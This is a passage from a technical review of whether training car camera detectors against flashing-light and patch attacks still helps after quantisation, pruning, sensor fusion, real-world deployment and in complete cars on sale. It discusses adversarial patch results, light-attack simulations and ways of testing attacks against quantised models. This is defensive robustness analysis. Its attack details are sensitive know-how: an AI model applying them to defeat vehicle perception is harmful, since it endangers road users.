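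A small change in a confidence score matters most near the detection threshold. Detectors commonly compute a number of any size, the logit, and convert it to a confidence score between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and quantisation lowers every logit by 0.1. A car in clear view goes from 0.95 to 0.945 and is still detected, but a car under a flashing lamp goes from 0.52 to 0.495 and is missed. Training against lamps tends to raise the scores of difficult cars to just above the threshold, so quantisation could undo some of the gain while leaving accuracy on ordinary scenes almost unchanged.

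The detector's internal signals must also be rounded, and bright light can cause errors at this step. The engineer runs sample images through the network to find the range that the 8-bit numbers must cover. If a signal never exceeds 6 in samples of ordinary scenes, the engineer may set its range from 0 to 6. A lamp that drives the signal to 10 then produces the same value as one that drives it to 6. Widening the range to 12 avoids this but doubles the gap between values. The sample images should therefore include flashing lamps, even if the detector was already trained on thousands of them.

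Pruning, which deletes weights that seem to contribute little, has a similar weakness, because weights that help only under emergency lights may look useless on ordinary footage. A carmaker that prunes the detector and then repairs it with further training on ordinary footage could remove much of what the earlier fine-tuning taught it. Rounding can also loosen the limit that a design such as LipSSD places on how far each layer can amplify a change. If rounding raised each layer's limit from 1 to 1.01, twenty layers together could amplify a change by a factor of 1.22.

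Rounding can also make a detector look more robust than it is. PGD attacks follow gradients, and a rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the search may get stuck. Testers can avoid this by computing the attack on the full-precision detector and running it on the quantised one, or by searching through trial and error, as an attacker with a lamp probably would.

Processing speed is the more visible difference between a desktop computer and a car's computer. If a car's chip took three times as long as a desktop graphics card to run the full Caracetamol with YOLOv3, each frame would take about 141 ms instead of 47, and a car at 100 km/h would travel 3.9 metres before the result was ready. The system would process about seven frames a second and discard the rest. AdROD's frame rate did fall steeply on a compact vehicle computer.

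If a carmaker quantises or prunes the detector so that the defence can run in the time available, the gain measured on the original version no longer applies. The miss rate, false detections and delay should all be measured on the version that goes into the car.

### Radar, lidar and thermal cameras

Other sensors can help because they don't depend on visible light. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. Some radar software ignores echoes from stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake needlessly for bridges, signs and barriers, but it may then ignore a parked fire engine too. Lidar uses its own laser pulses, usually infrared, and filters out most other light, though a strong source at the same wavelength could still interfere. A thermal camera records heat, so it can pick out a person behind a bright LED lamp, but a car parked for hours may be nearly as cool as the road.

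Training a camera detector does not directly help these sensors, because they produce different data and the networks that process it have their own weights. How much the improved detector helps the car depends on how the software combines data from all the sensors, which is called fusion.

Suppose the camera misses a car in 40% of frames under a flashing lamp, the radar misses it in 10%, and the two fail independently. Suppose training then reduces the camera's misses to 20% of frames.

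| Rule for accepting a car | Missed before training | Missed after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
| Both sensors must agree | 46% | 28% | 18 points |

The same training adds nine times as many points under the second rule. The first rule misses far fewer cars, but it also accepts false detections from either sensor, so a carmaker can't simply choose it for safety. In practice, the sensors' failures may not be independent, because a small or distant car is hard for both to detect.

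Many systems instead combine the sensors' data inside one network, whose later layers depend on the particular signals that the camera part produces. Fine-tuning the camera part alone changes those signals, and the later layers may give them too much or too little weight relative to the lidar until they are trained further too. Combining data inside a network can also spread errors from a single sensor, which may be why the visible laser patterns that Solanki and colleagues tested disrupted combined camera and lidar data.

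### From a digital test to a physical scene

Attacks that work well in digital images do not always work well outdoors. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a YOLOv3 detector for aerial photographs, comparing patches on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. They first pasted the patterns into images, then tested printed versions, filmed from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres.

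The table compares the two placements on the same street. The objectness score is YOLOv3's measure of whether a box contains an object. The last column covers two cars parked in the sun. It gives the average score with the patch divided by the average score without it, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Patch | Average fall in objectness, digital | mAP, digital (56.2 with no patch) | Score ratio, physical |
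|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, on the roof | 72.6% | 6.0 | 0.251 and 0.285 |
| Optimised, around the car | 85.5% | 7.5 | 0.429 and 0.748 |
| Random pattern, on the roof | 29.1% | 20.0 | – |

By the objectness measure, the strips around the car were a stronger attack than the roof patch in the digital test but a weaker one outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips have to be in exactly the right place relative to the car, which is easy in an image file but hard on a street, while a roof patch moves with the car. That is plausible, but by mAP the roof patch was already slightly stronger in the digital test, so some of the apparent reversal comes from the choice of measure.

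The same problem affects another of their conclusions. They report that adding simulated weather while optimising a patch makes the attack weaker. In all six comparisons, the patches optimised with weather did reduce objectness less, but they reduced mAP more. A defender who wanted the most harmful patches for adversarial training would therefore choose differently depending on the metric.

Covering the roof with the random pattern lowered mAP from 56.2 to 20.0, a drop 72% as large as the one caused by the optimised patch. The physical results don't include a random pattern, so optimisation may explain less of the outdoor effect than the ratios suggest. They also cover only three cars, and their caption cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the recordings may be older than the paper. Woo and Lee trained no defence, so the experiment tests only whether attacks still work outdoors.

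There is some evidence that a training gain can carry over from digital to physical attacks. In a test at one site, ARMOR, a fine-tuning method for aerial cameras, kept average confidence in cars under a transferred patch 0.37 higher than ordinary fine-tuning did, whether the patch was digital or printed. Results for light attacks may carry over less easily from simulation to real roads, because the simulation has to reproduce the lens and camera as well as the pattern.

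In the FLASH simulations of a room at night, the picture got steadily darker as the power of the pulsed lamp rose, by 15% at 2 watts and 80% at 20 watts, with the lamp four metres away. In the daytime version, brightness changed by no more than 3.5% at any power. The real cameras also reacted most in dim conditions, but several produced brighter pictures than they did under steady light. The percentages can't be compared directly, because the simulation compares pulsed light with no added light. Still, training a detector only on the simulated darkening would give it no examples of the brightening.

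Commercial products add software that most experiments leave out, such as a memory for traffic signs already detected. Suppose a sign is in view for 30 frames and an attack hides it with an 80% chance in each frame, independently of the others. The chance that the system misses the sign in all 30 frames is about 0.1%. Training that cut the miss rate to 40% would look like a great success in a frame-by-frame test but would hardly change what the car does. Real misses cluster in consecutive frames, so the chance of missing the sign entirely is higher than 0.1%, but only tests of the complete system can measure it.

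Light attacks have worked on complete systems. Jiang and colleagues report that researchers demonstrated projected phantoms on a Tesla and on the Mobileye 630, a commercial driver assistance unit, and proposed a countermeasure called GhostBusters. Academic attacks usually target public detectors, but a carmaker can't assume that its product is therefore safe.

### Reflective clothing and cars on sale

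In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC published a night test of automatic emergency braking in six cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. The test involved no attacks, and the only unusual light was from the cars' own headlights, reflected back by reflective clothing. It is relevant here because it measured whole cars and because a reflective strip, like a lamp, puts a very bright area next to a dark one.

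In *ADAC-Studie* (2026), ADAC first found the highest speed at which each car avoided hitting adult and child dummies in ordinary dark clothing, then repeated the test at that speed with other clothes. All six cars stopped for an adult in a simple reflective vest. Nearly all of them detected an adult in the standard reflective workwear of police, rescue and road workers much too late or not at all. They also failed with a child in reflective clothing and a school bag, except for the Mercedes.

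The test is sensitive because each car starts at its highest safe speed, where a short delay is enough to cause a collision. ADAC warned against ranking the cars because these speeds differed. The test's sensitivity does not explain why some cars never braked. All six cars passed with the simple vest, which served as a control, so reflective material alone was not enough to cause the failure.

Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* reports that the six cars included some with a camera and radar and some with cameras alone. Radar therefore did not guarantee success. ADAC suspects that the sensors register something in the road but the software fails to classify it as a person, perhaps because of reflectors low on the child's body. If so, a software update could help, and retraining would be an obvious option. But ADAC did not establish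 the cause in any individual car. Repeating the test at the same speeds after such an update would properly measure any gain in a car on sale.

American tests gave similar but more varied results. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 vehicle models at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing the road, varying its clothing and the street lighting. Their employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, presented the work under the title *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*.

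Cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years avoided 60% of night-time collisions in a test by the motoring organisation AAA, up from zero in its 2019 test, AASHTO Journal reports. High-visibility clothing helped some of the cars but made others fail to detect the pedestrian at all. The two tests used different cars, so the rise does not measure the effect of any one change. The results still show that a large improvement in the standard test need not extend to a person dressed differently. Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, tests braking for pedestrians at night but does not vary their clothing, so a carmaker could earn a high score without anyone noticing this weakness.

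Reflective clothing is still worth wearing, since ADAC judges that being visible to human drivers prevents far more harm than the braking failures cause.

### The regulator's complaint about emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to "flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire, and traffic cones". It called this a functional insufficiency, said emergency scenes are not rare edge cases, and announced that it would meet with developers by the end of the month.

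The letter contains no technical explanation, and Carrier Management (2026) notes that NHTSA identified no specific incidents or companies. A car might detect a fire engine but not treat its lights as a signal to keep away, it might fail to detect the lights, or the lights might prevent the detector from recognizing the vehicle, as in the PaniCar recordings. Only the last would be evidence for the PaniCar effect, and the letter doesn't give enough detail to distinguish the three.

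The remedies also differ. A car that can't interpret the lights needs a lamp detector and better rules for planning its route. Fine-tuning a vehicle detector on synthetic flashes wouldn't fix that fault, however well the gain carried over. NHTSA has begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. A standard that covered emergency scenes could require developers to report failures to interpret lights separately from failures to detect vehicles.

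### Where a gain has been measured

The table sets evidence about attacks and failures beside evidence about training, for the studies discussed so far.

| What changes | Evidence about the problem | Was a training gain measured after the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | PaniCar effect in footage from seven driver assistance cameras | Partly. Caracetamol raised confidence on footage from mixed cameras, with no results for each camera |
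| ISP | Attacks on a classifier often failed on another ISP (*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*) | No |
| HDR or flicker-suppressing sensor | Eight cameras responded differently to FLASH | No |
| Numerical precision or pruning | None for light | No |
| Chip | Much lower frame rate with AdROD's ten detectors on a vehicle computer | Speed only |
| Added radar, lidar or thermal camera | Laser patterns disrupted combined camera and lidar data | No |
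| Digital test to physical scene | Patch rankings changed by one measure (Woo and Lee) | Yes for printed patches, with ARMOR. For flashing lights, only Caracetamol's confidence scores on real footage |
| Complete car on sale | Most of six cars failed with reflective workwear in ADAC's test | No |
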